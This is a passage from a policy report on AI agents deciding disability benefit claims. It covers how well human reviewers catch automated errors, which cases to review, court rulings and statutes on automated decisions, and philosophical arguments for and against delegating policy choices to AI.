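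An official who spends five minutes on each file gets through 96 in an eight-hour day. If 3,800 of the 100,000 decisions are wrong, as in the earlier calculation, fewer than four of those files contain a wrong decision on average. The official could approve every file and be right about 96% of the time.

Reviewers can also make things worse by overturning correct decisions. Suppose they correct half of the 3,800 wrong decisions but overturn 2% of the 96,200 correct ones. They would remove 1,900 errors and add about 1,900. Before paying for 52 reviewers, the office should find out how often they overturn correct decisions.

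### How well people check automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without looking for evidence against it. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP rules. Thirty-one worked without advice, and the other 94 saw chatbot suggestions whose overall accuracy the researchers had set at between 53% and 100%.

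Caseworkers without advice answered 49% of the questions correctly. Those advised by the least accurate chatbots scored 57%, and those advised by the most accurate ones scored 76%. The most accurate chatbots were right at least 96% of the time, so the caseworkers they advised would have done much better by always following the advice.

Wrong suggestions made the caseworkers much less accurate. On 35 questions where the researchers could compare the groups, accuracy was 38% without advice and 18.5% with a wrong suggestion. On the four easy questions among them, it fell from 75% to about 30%. The caseworkers said they followed roughly 70% of suggestions, and this rate did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its actual accuracy (0.04).

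These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but don't decide claims. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, and more than a third failed an attention check. An official with the application form open should do better at catching a reversed date. The experiment is more relevant to questions about complicated rules, where a reviewer may not know the answer either.

Other experiments have found less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. The gap is probably too large to be chance, but it could be due to training, selection or something else about the cadets.

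*‘Just like I thought’* tested Dutch police officers with a mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional judgement, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Such reviewers can catch a mistake that conflicts with their experience but are less likely to catch one that confirms a prejudice. An official who already suspects claimants with inconsistent dates might readily approve the refusal of the woman's claim.

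None of these experiments tested officials who approve the combined work of several agents. That task could be harder, because by the time the woman's file reaches an official, four agents have produced documents that all give the date as 4 May.

### Whether required review makes bad systems acceptable

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human review can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, most of which treat a person's involvement as a reason to allow an algorithm that would otherwise be too risky. But research suggests that people rely on an algorithm's wrong advice and override its correct advice. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Green concludes that the requirement gives the public a false sense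 of security and allows agencies to adopt systems they could not otherwise defend.

Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so it has no purpose if it is not allowed to change any.

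But Green himself cites *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk tool's errors. Much of his other evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where a judge can't look up the correct answer. His pessimism about human review is probably too strong for checks against a record, such as comparing the date on a form with the one in the case file.

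His argument is harder to answer when the system does the wrong thing accurately. If the benefit office lowered its fraud threshold from 80 to 70, a reviewer could confirm that each of the 3,000 additional files scored above 70. The review would find no errors, and the office could say that a person had approved every payment delay, although nobody had reviewed the threshold.

Green would keep people in these decisions. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and publish evidence that people can oversee it. The public would then have to approve the plan. This would slow down useful systems as well as harmful ones, and he limits it to high-stakes decisions. At a minimum, the benefit office could publish how many planted errors its reviewers caught.

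### The moral crumple zone

Required review can also move blame to the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator nearest to an automated system's failure may take the blame even if they had little control, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

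Green gives the example of Detroit police arresting an innocent Black man solely because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. The police chief called the investigation "sloppy", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible, because the chief chose to use the system and the companies chose to supply it.

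One reply is that the investigators did make an avoidable mistake, and blaming their superiors doesn't excuse them. Another is that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for their decisions. Both *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and *Computer Says No* (2021) cite research showing that accountability reduces automation bias. If an office never blamed its reviewers, they might review decisions less carefully.

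A fair compromise would be to hold reviewers responsible for how they checked a case, to the extent that they had the means to check it. An official who must approve 200 refusals in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If that official misses a reversed date, most of the fault lies with the manager who set the quota. An official with 20 files a day has 24 minutes for each, so lack of time would not excuse failing to open the application form.

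### What six German officials reported

How an agency approves technology also affects what its reviewers can catch. Schmitz and colleagues interviewed six German officials from three federal, two state and one municipal agency. The officials described data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility units that work separately from project teams and can often veto a project. Specific events typically trigger these units' involvement, such as the start of a project or the use of a new kind of data. Once the units have approved a project, the agencies generally do not treat oversight as a continuing task.

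Some interviewees said that teams reduced the scope of their projects before approaching these units. They also said that staff outside the digital units had limited digital skills and heavy workloads, so supervising an imperfect system felt like an extra burden. Projects went better when experts from different departments worked together from the start. Only one interviewee mentioned a body with formal authority specifically over AI.

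Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agents need continuous oversight and that the departments using them should do more of it. In the benefit office, a model update might trigger a new approval, but gradual drift would not, because no single event marks its beginning.

Six interviews can reveal a problem and suggest how it arises, but they can't show how common it is. Even with a random sample, if only 61% of agencies had a problem, all six officials would report it about 5% of the time. If 30% of agencies had it, none of the six would report it about 12% of the time. This sample wasn't random, because the officials came from a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated. The interviews mainly covered existing digital projects, so the researchers partly inferred their conclusions about agents.

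### Choosing which cases to review

The benefit office could review every case, a random sample, the cases with the highest estimated risk, or only those that someone appeals. The table assumes that 3,800 decisions a month are wrong and that the riskiest tenth of cases contains 40% of them. It also assumes that half of the wrong decisions are refusals and that one in ten of the people affected appeals.

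| Cases reviewed | Time per case | Officials needed | Wrong decisions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 5 minutes | 52 | 3,800 |
| Random 1,000 | 1 hour | 6 | 38 |
| Riskiest 10,000 | 5 minutes | 5 | 1,520 |
| Appeals only | Varies | Depends on the number of appeals | 190 |

When officials review every case, they see each wrong decision but may not notice that it is wrong. An official who spent five minutes checking the woman's case file would probably miss the error, because the file is internally consistent.

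A random sample can be used to estimate the error rate, though reviewing it corrects few errors. With 38 wrong decisions in a sample of 1,000, the office could estimate that between 2.6% and 5% of all its decisions were wrong. The hour per case matters because a hasty review would miss errors and make the rate look too low. In SNAP quality control reviews, auditors interview the household again and collect new information. Random samples are poor at finding rare problems. If an error affected ten people a month, there would be a 90% chance that none of them was in the sample. U.S. Digital Response's *Is This Working?* notes that states use random samples to estimate their error rate, and recommends risk scores for choosing which cases to correct.

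Risk-based review finds many more errors for the same effort, but it misses those that look ordinary. A model trained on past mistakes may rate a new kind of mistake as low risk. Training data can also leave out whole categories of error. The SNAP audit data that Chohlas-Wood uses covers households receiving benefits, so a model trained on it would learn nothing directly about people the state had wrongly refused. Disagreement among agents is a poor trigger for review on its own, because it misses false consensus.

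Chohlas-Wood used this data to simulate three ways of checking cases before payment. Officials could check the cases with the highest risk scores, check specific discrepancies that an AI system had flagged, or combine the two methods. From October 2027, states whose payment error rate reaches 6% will have to pay part of the cost of benefits, and 27 of the 49 jurisdictions in the simulation started at or above that rate. Using AI flags alone brought 19 of the 27 below 6%, using risk scores alone brought 25 below, and combining them brought 26 below. Where both risk scores alone and the combination succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much review time as the combination.

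The assumptions explain much of that advantage. In the simulation, 80% of flags are correct, and an official takes five minutes to check one and corrects 80% of the real errors, or 7.7 an hour. An ordinary check of one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, so an official could correct at most three errors an hour, even if every part contained one. The combination remained cheaper in most jurisdictions under the other assumptions Chohlas-Wood tried, but nobody has yet shown that AI can flag SNAP errors this reliably.

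The simulation also illustrates two limits of AI flags. They can't reveal income from a job that the applicant never mentioned and that left no sign in the documents. In the combined method, officials who checked a flag also did not search the rest of the case, which was one reason Washington, D.C. stayed above 6%. Similarly, a reviewer told to check a claimant's address may never look at the date.

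Review on appeal draws on information that the office may lack, such as when the claimant's condition began. But it helps only those who appeal. Green points out that many people don't know they can ask for a review or lack the means to do so, and that the harm continues while people wait for one. Appeals also uncover almost no wrongly granted claims, because the people who receive the money have no reason to complain.

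The office would probably do best to review the riskiest cases and the appeals, along with a small random sample of everything else. The sample would show whether errors were increasing among cases with lower risk scores. When reviewers found an unfamiliar kind of error, officials could search for similar cases and add that error to the next test.

### What a reviewer needs

Officials need enough time to disagree with a decision as well as to approve it. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, time pressure and complex tasks may increase reliance on automated advice. If an office can't afford more reviewers, its current reviewers should check fewer cases properly instead of spending less time on each one.

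Officials reviewing cases also need the original documents, not only the case file. It would be harder for them to simply agree with the agents if they saw the application and the doctors' reports first, and were asked for a preliminary view before seeing the agents' proposal and the fraud score. Green considers this kind of prompt promising. Reviewing cases this way takes longer than approving a finished proposal, so it suits a selected group of cases better than all 100,000.

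The office can measure officials' competence by adding files with known answers to their review queue. If an official misses 60 of 100 planted errors, that official's review catches about 40% of such errors. The test should include correct files too, to show how often the official wrongly overturns them. Officials should also decide some claims without the agents, because people can lose skills they no longer use.

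Finally, reviewers need the power to overrule the agents. Allegheny County has required staff to justify overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval. This rule may prevent careless changes, but it also makes disagreeing much more work than agreeing. The benefit office could ask for a short reason whether reviewers agree or disagree, and keep override counts out of performance targets. A reviewer who finds ten reversed dates in one morning should also be able to put every similar case on hold, because otherwise the agents will repeat the mistake faster than officials can correct it.

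## What the law counts as a decision, and who may delegate it

An official's review can matter legally even when it does not change the outcome. In some countries it affects whether the letter a claimant receives counts as a decision, and in others whether the office was allowed to send it. Legislatures and courts settled most of these rules before AI agents existed, so applying them to the benefit office's five agents involves some guesswork.

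### A letter that was not a decision

In 2014 an Australian taxpayer, Joseph Pintarich, owed about $1,157,000, of which about $335,000 was interest. He asked the tax office to waive the interest. The officer handling his request typed some information into a computer system, which generated a letter agreeing to accept $839,115.43 as a payout figure that included interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Relying on it, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him the letter had been a mistake and refused to waive more than a very small part of the interest.

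In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia dismissed Pintarich's appeal, although all three judges read the tax office's letter as he did. Two of them held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. The tax office had therefore made no decision to waive the interest.

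Justice Kerr disagreed. He would have asked whether the officer was following the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He compared the letter to one that an officer dictates, gets back with an error in it, and signs without checking. He also thought the majority's test was becoming outdated, because automated systems already made decisions that no person had thought about. The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted they would be. According to The Tax Institute (2018), the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little chance of success.

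Kerr's test suits an automated office better. Kerr treated correcting a decision as a separate matter from whether there was one. This responds to the objection that the test would bind the office to its software's mistakes, which could be expensive if a fault sent 10,000 grant letters. The office could still use whatever legal powers it had to correct the letters, and it would have to justify doing so.

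Huggins (2018) says in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* that the case raises questions about whether traditional doctrines are still fit for purpose. A legislature can avoid the problem by providing that a computer's output counts as the agency's decision. Kerr gave Australia's business names law as an example, and the country's social security law has a similar provision.

Without such a provision, the woman whose date the intake agent reversed could argue that the office had never decided her claim, and ask a court to order it to decide. But she might be unable to challenge the refusal or demand reasons for it, because Australia's main judicial review statute gives both rights only for decisions. The office might also pay a successful claimant for six months, then find that no official had considered her claim and tell her that the grant letter had no legal effect.

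### A score that was a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits in principle certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) reports that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted that rule in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman identified as OQ had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores, but refused to reveal which factors it used or their weights. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

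In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that the prohibition on automated decisions applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The court found that SCHUFA's credit score met all three conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The court therefore treated producing a score as a decision in itself when the score plays such a determining role.

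The judges were concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not require SCHUFA to explain the score, and the bank generally would not have the information to explain it either.

One commentator objects that this weakens legal protection, as Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) report in *Germany*, a study of automated decisions by German authorities. It is fairly easy to establish whether a person took part in a decision, but harder to prove how much a score influenced that person. If officials at the benefit office approve 98% of the eligibility agent's proposals, they may be deferring to it, or the proposals may be good. Testing officials with planted errors would give better evidence. If they approve 95 of 100 proposals that the office knows to be wrong, the agent is effectively making the decisions.

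### The five agents under both rulings

The Australian judges had to determine whether an official had used a statutory power, while the European judges had to determine when data protection safeguards apply. Because these are different questions, a country could consistently adopt both rulings. The table shows how they would probably apply to the benefit office if no statute provided otherwise.

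| Agent | Under *Pintarich* | Under the SCHUFA ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Not a decision | Probably not a decision, because the agent records facts and does not evaluate the claimant |
| Medical evidence | Not a decision | Possibly a decision, if the later steps nearly always follow its findings |
| Eligibility | Not a decision until an official considers the proposal and the office issues the result | Probably a decision, if officials nearly always approve the proposals |
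| Fraud check | Doubtful, unless an official considers whether to hold the payment | Very likely a decision, because a score above 80 stops payment |
| Decision letter | Only the outward expression of a decision | Probably not a decision, because the letter reports an earlier result |

The woman was refused because of the intake agent's mistake, but that agent's output probably isn't a decision under either ruling. This does little harm if she can challenge the refusal, since a tribunal can then examine everything that led to it. It does more harm if legal safeguards apply only to the step that counts as the decision. An office could then explain the eligibility agent's calculation fully without saying where the date came from.

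The SCHUFA ruling also fits less well when one body controls all the agents. The judges stressed that the case involved three parties, with the information divided between two of them. The benefit office controls all five of its agents, so a court could simply treat the final refusal as the automated decision and require the office to explain all of it. The ruling would matter more if the tax office's agent sent a fraud score to the benefit office's agent, because the benefit office would then be in the bank's position.

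### When an office may automate a decision

Even if a refusal counts as a decision, the office may have had no right to automate it. Section 35a, added to Germany's Administrative Procedure Act in 2017, allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation (Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* reproduces the text). Discretion lets an official choose among several lawful outcomes. A margin of appreciation covers assessments that courts review only in part, such as exam grading.

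Under these conditions the legislature, rather than the authority, chooses which procedures to automate, and so far it has chosen few. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration as the practical examples. They add that some decisions involve no discretion but still depend on vague terms, such as "prevailing public interest", that an algorithm can't apply. The legislative history does not support reading section 35a as excluding those decisions too, although some scholars would like to read it that way.

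A separate, looser rule in the social code would apply to a German benefit office. It permits full automation unless something about the individual case gives a reason for an official to handle it. The authority must also consider relevant information from the claimant that the automated procedure would miss. If the woman had explained in a covering letter that she fell ill on Easter Sunday (5 April 2026), and the intake agent read only the form, the office would probably have broken this rule. The tax code goes further by letting taxpayers ask for an official's attention in a special section of the return.

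According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, scholars tend to regard a decision automated without the legal basis required by section 35a as unlawful but not void. The breach may make no difference in court, because German judges can disregard procedural errors. Automating a decision that requires discretion is a more serious flaw and may make the decision void.

An authority can also avoid section 35a by keeping an official involved, since German law places few limits on software that only supports decisions. This gives an office a reason to add a reviewer who approves everything. The SCHUFA ruling limits the advantage of doing so, because an agent's output may count as an automated decision under the GDPR even when an official signs the letter. Changing the German rule does not seem to be a priority. The interior committee's summary of its proposed amendments in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung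 und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026) focuses on matters such as electronic communication and does not include section 35a.

Austria's default rule is stricter. According to a document from the Austrian Parliament, a person must approve an authority's decisions in administrative proceedings, although special laws already let authorities grant some benefits, such as family allowance, without an application.

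### The French limit on algorithms that change their own rules

In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, upheld a law allowing authorities to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. The challengers had argued that authorities would be giving up their power to assess individual cases, and that self-learning algorithms would apply rules nobody knew. The Council replied that the law allowed an algorithm to apply only rules and criteria set in advance by the body responsible for it. It relied on three safeguards:

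- The decision must state that it is based on an algorithm, and the authority must describe the algorithm's main features to anyone affected who asks. If it can't do so without revealing a protected secret, it can't use the algorithm as the sole basis.
- The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which can't rely on the algorithm alone when it decides the appeal.
- The algorithm must not process sensitive data, which includes data about health.

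The last safeguard would prevent the benefit office from deciding disability claims in France without an official, however accurate its agents were.

The Council added that the responsible body must understand the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in plain terms, how the algorithm handled their case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without that body's control and approval therefore can't be the sole basis for a decision.

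It is unclear whether the ban on systems that revise themselves covers an agent that looks up earlier decisions, because the supplier could say that the underlying model stays the same. Applying the ban seems better, since it exists so that the office can explain the rule it applied. If the walking limit falls from 50 metres to 38 because the agent copies its own precedents, the rule that claimants face has changed without anyone's approval. The office could comply by having an official approve each precedent before the agents use it, or by allowing no precedents.

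### American limits on passing power to outsiders

In the United States, an agency can usually delegate its powers to its own staff, but delegating them outside the agency is harder. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court struck down the communications regulator's attempt to let state regulators decide which parts of their networks telephone companies had to share. The court said an agency may not hand its decisions to outsiders unless Congress has clearly allowed it, because outsiders may have different aims and delegating to them makes it less clear who is accountable. An agency may still ask outsiders for facts and advice.

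The Supreme Court accepted fairly light control in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission relied on a private company's financial projections to set charges for a telephone subsidy fund. The Court allowed this because the regulator kept the final say, although under its rules the projections took effect if it did nothing for 14 days. A benefit office could similarly argue that its officials keep the final say if they can stop any of the agents' proposals, even if they rarely do.

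An AI agent is not legally an outside party, so courts would probably treat it as a tool of the agency. The case is harder when a supplier makes choices through the tool. For example, if the supplier sets the fraud threshold at 80 and nobody at the agency knows, a private company has decided whose payments to delay.

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that existing American administrative law can accommodate machine learning. In their view, officials who choose an algorithm's objective are using a tool, much as they would use a measuring device. The traditional worry about private delegates is that they will serve their own interests, but an algorithm has no interests of its own. Coglianese and Lehr also considered the constitutional right to due process. An accurate algorithm could do well on the test courts use for that right, which comes from *Mathews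 v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about disability benefits. The test weighs the claimant's interest, the risk of error and the likely value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government.

Coglianese and Lehr's argument about delegation is strongest when officials have written the objective down precisely, as they must for the kind of algorithm the two had in mind. It is weaker for an agent told to "obtain recent medical evidence", which has to work out what counts as recent, and weaker still if one agent writes another's instructions. The office could respond by defining "recent" as six months and having an official approve every standing instruction. The due process test could also favour the woman, because asking her to confirm the date would have been almost no burden and would probably have prevented the refusal.

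### The duty to give reasons

Many countries require authorities to give reasons for refusing a benefit. In the US, a court can uphold a federal agency's decision only on the grounds the agency relied on at the time, a rule that goes back to *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). An office therefore takes a risk if one agent proposes the eligibility decision and another writes the letter explaining it. If the letter gives a plausible reason that played no part in the refusal, the office can't safely defend the refusal on that ground, and the real reason may not appear in the letter.

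German law has long exempted automated decisions from the duty to give reasons when the circumstances make reasons unnecessary. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite a legal commentary that calls this exception dead law. They also report the view that reasons are especially useful for automated decisions because reasons make up for some of the opacity of those decisions.

Data protection law gives people a separate right to an explanation. In 2025, the CJEU ruled on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that had led to a customer being refused a mobile phone contract. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that the company does not have to disclose the algorithm. The judges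 suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes the information includes a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which will balance the company's interests against the customer's, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

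The benefit office would not meet this standard if it told the woman only that it had compared her evidence with the conditions of the benefit. It would do better to tell her that it read "5/4/2026" on page 2 as 4 May, calculated five and a half months, and would have found the six-month condition met if the date had been 5 April. She could then correct the mistake in one sentence. The word "actually" matters most when several agents contribute, because the office can't know what procedure it applied unless it has kept the trace.

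### Reaching a person

The GDPR allows a fully automated decision if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Under the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling, that protection includes at least the rights to have a person intervene, to express a view and to challenge the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data, which a disability-benefit office can hardly avoid using. Without the claimant's explicit consent, the office would need a law that serves a substantial public interest and contains suitable safeguards. Bavaria also requires authorities that fully automate a procedure to offer advice and hearings by non-digital means, with contact details that people can easily find.

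The UK has moved in the other direction. Its *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the general prohibition the UK had inherited from the EU, and treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from prohibition with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. The new rules apply only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026. They require organisations to tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

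The looser rules do not cover sensitive data, according to Mondaq's *UK data reform becomes reality*. An office could therefore automate a decision about a parking permit more easily than one about a disability. People can also disagree about what counts as "meaningful" involvement. For example, an official who approves 200 refusals a day is probably not meaningfully involved in them. The UK data protection regulator began consulting on new guidance in March 2026.

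### Rules written for automated systems and AI

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits. These systems must keep automatic logs and allow human oversight, and authorities must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits.

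The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. A supplier could argue that the intake agent, assessed separately, is exempt, even though its date decided the woman's claim. That argument fails if the five agents count as one system, which is the more sensible reading because they serve a single purpose. The Act requires documentation of how a high-risk system interacts with other AI systems, but has no specific rules for handoffs.

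Australia began consulting in November 2024 on a general legal framework for automated decisions, following the Robodebt inquiry. Under a narrower duty that takes effect on 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the federal Privacy Act, including federal agencies, will have to explain in their privacy policies how they use computer programs to make significant decisions about people. The duty also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to making such a decision, so it would probably include the eligibility agent even if an official signed every refusal. But a privacy policy describes the system in general, so the woman couldn't learn from it what happened to her date.

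Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an internal government policy that binds federal departments. It applies to systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so a department can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer. Departments must assess each system's impact on a four-level scale, and a person must make the final decision at the top two levels.

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office covers US federal agencies' use of AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. It gave agencies a year to introduce safeguards such as testing before use, ongoing monitoring and a way for people to appeal. It gives claimants no rights they could enforce in court, and it does not cover state benefit offices.

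Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, deals with agents most directly. This voluntary framework recommends limiting what agents can do, keeping people accountable for them, and testing agents together as well as separately.

| Rules | Binding? | Do they address several agents interacting? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, once the high-risk duties apply | Only in part, through documentation of links with other AI systems |
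| Australia's privacy duty | Yes, from 10 December 2026 | No |
| Canada's directive | Yes, on federal departments | No |
| US budget office memorandum | Yes, on federal agencies | No |
| Singapore's framework | No | Yes |

A legislature could fill much of this gap without writing a law about AI agents. The benefit statute could provide that any outcome the office sends to a claimant is the office's decision, whoever or whatever produced it, and that the claimant can challenge every step that led to it. It could also require the office to explain any output that later steps nearly always follow, even if the output came from another agency. These provisions would not determine which choices the office should leave to its agents.

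## The case for delegating policy choices, and the objections from reasons and authority

A legislature that could lawfully let AI agents make policy choices would still have to decide whether it should. The main argument for delegating is instrumental, meaning that it judges a way of making decisions by its results. Two objections apply even if the results are good. People may be unable to learn the reasons for a policy, and whoever imposes it may have no right to do so.

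### Better forecasts, consistency and fewer private interests

Suppose a ministry must decide how long a doctor's report stays valid in a benefit claim. A short period means more appointments and longer waits for claimants, while a long one means the office relies on more outdated reports. AI agents could use millions of past claims to forecast the effects of every period from one month to three years. They could also compare the new rule with every existing one and find, for example, that the pension office accepts reports twice as old. Ministers and their advisers rarely have time to do either.

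The agents would not need to win an election and would have no friends in the medical profession. *Synthetic political actors* (2026) describes objectivity and neutrality as part of the promise of AI-driven candidates and parties.

Even critics of government by algorithm accept much of this case. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), points out that tax agencies are often understaffed, and that algorithms can find patterns across financial datasets that officials would miss. He also discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Danaher doesn't fully endorse it, because designers can build their own biases into the software, but he thinks careful designers could reduce those biases.

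### A technocracy that leaves basic goals to people

Technocracy normally means rule by technical experts. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, considers having AI make policy instead, while people keep control of society's basic goals. He starts from the premise that the first purpose of politics is to find a society's fundamental values, and that the society should then adopt the policies that best serve them. He argues that if AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies in certain areas, such as engineering and economics, it should have the power to do so.

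To test this argument, Sætra imagines a "magical decision box" that receives goals and constraints and returns policies. The box has outperformed human experts in rigorous tests and made no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. He would use it if it really had no human makers. He is more cautious about AI because its makers' values and pursuit of profit can influence it, which means that an agent with no interests of its own may still serve its supplier's interests.

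He therefore requires that people choose the fundamental values democratically, that supervisors watch for bias and failures, and that the government be able to take back control. The Covid-19 pandemic showed why a backup is necessary when it caused problems for many models trained on normal behaviour.

Sætra calls his defence shallow partly because it sets aside bias, privacy and the loss of freedom. He also says the defence is void until AI has the abilities that the defence assumes. According to the University of Oslo, he argues that people who value human involvement in politics may need new and stronger defences of it.

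The box's record is a weaker reason for trust than it seems. If one in 20 of its policies were seriously wrong, it would have an 8% chance of producing 50 in a row without a serious mistake. A government may need decades to try 50 major policies, and the effects of each can take years to appear. Simulations are faster, but they test a policy only in the simulated world. Sætra's example of an AI system finding tax policies that raise productivity and reduce inequality comes from a simulation.

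### Whether goals can be separated from means

Suppose the legislature tells the benefit office to decide claims quickly and correctly, and gives it an extra $10 million. The office's AI agents forecast the monthly effects of three plans on its 100,000 claims, and every forecast is right.

| Plan | Fall in average wait | Total days of waiting saved | Wrong decisions prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: spend everything on speed | 20 days | 2,000,000 | 0 |
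| B: spend everything on accuracy | None | 0 | 2,000 |
| C: spend half on each | 14 days | 1,400,000 | 1,400 |

The best plan depends on how many days of waiting are worth accepting to prevent one wrong decision. Plan A is best if that number is below about 430, plan C if it is between about 430 and 2,330, and plan B if it is higher. The legislature's goals don't specify the number. If the agents use 400, they will choose plan A, and 1,400 people a month will receive wrong decisions that plan C would have prevented. If they use 500, they will choose plan C, and the average claimant will wait six days longer than under plan A.

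A defender of delegation could reply that the legislature should set the number itself. That would work here, but the legislature would soon have to set others. For example, a wrong refusal may be worse than a wrong payment, and a day's wait is worse for someone with no income than for someone with savings. An office with ten aims would need at least nine such weights. Legislators may also not know which weight they would choose until they have seen the results of each.

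The agents could instead show legislators the three plans and the points at which a different one becomes best, and let the legislators choose. Sætra would probably welcome this, because he accepts that technical questions are also political. He describes WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design an algorithm for a food-donation service. The project made the service more efficient and improved its perceived fairness. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) notes that people who support drawing an AI system's values from the public usually defend this on political grounds, without claiming that it finds the morally right answer.

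But people delegate less of the policy as they set more of the weights themselves. The instrumental case is therefore strong for forecasting and for finding options nobody had considered. It is much weaker for choosing among options that benefit different people, because a forecast can't show whose interests should come first.

### The opacity objection

Algocracy is rule in which algorithms structure or make the decisions that bind people. It doesn't require machines to seize power, and officials may still sign every decision. Danaher argues that it threatens legitimacy, the property that gives a public procedure the right to exercise authority over people:

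1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits people's ability to do either.
3. Relying on such systems therefore threatens legitimate decision-making.

On the first premise, he thinks people need to know more than a system's general purpose. Taxpayers who know that an algorithm selects likely tax evaders must also be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses. Otherwise the state would be coercing them without respecting their moral equality.

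Danaher gives three reasons for the second premise. Companies and governments keep algorithms secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers may not understand, and new algorithms work on top of older ones, so the output comes from their interaction. The last reason applies especially well to multi-agent systems. He compares the result to an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm stores goods wherever there is space. The workers know why the system is efficient, but they can't find anything without it. He fears that governments could end up in a similar position by adopting one useful system after another.

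*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* replies that the problem may be overestimated, partly because many systems use simpler models, such as decision trees, that people can interpret. This reply is less reassuring for AI agents, which run on large language models.

In reply, Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, suggests weakening the first premise, so that a lack of understanding counts against legitimacy without necessarily destroying it. He then argues that critics compare real machines with ideal people. In his main example, Queen Oona judges criminal cases and is prone to bias. Her verdicts become more accurate when a sage who never explains herself begins to advise her. If the sage is even more accurate on her own, Chomanski thinks it is better for the queen to defer to her whenever they disagree.

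Human judges' explanations can also be unreliable. Chomanski cites research on bail in which judges mentioned many factors, including the defendant's ties to the community, but in practice followed the prosecutor's recommendation. If officials' stated reasons are often not their real ones, replacing the officials with an algorithm may reduce transparency less than it seems.

He doesn't think just any explanation is enough. He compares an algorithm that people can understand only after expensive training to a city's public consultation held in a place people can reach only by helicopter. The people the algorithm affects most may be the least able to afford the training. But he points to research showing that most voters already know little about how governments make decisions. He concludes that they may lose little if algorithms make those decisions, and that the results should matter more.

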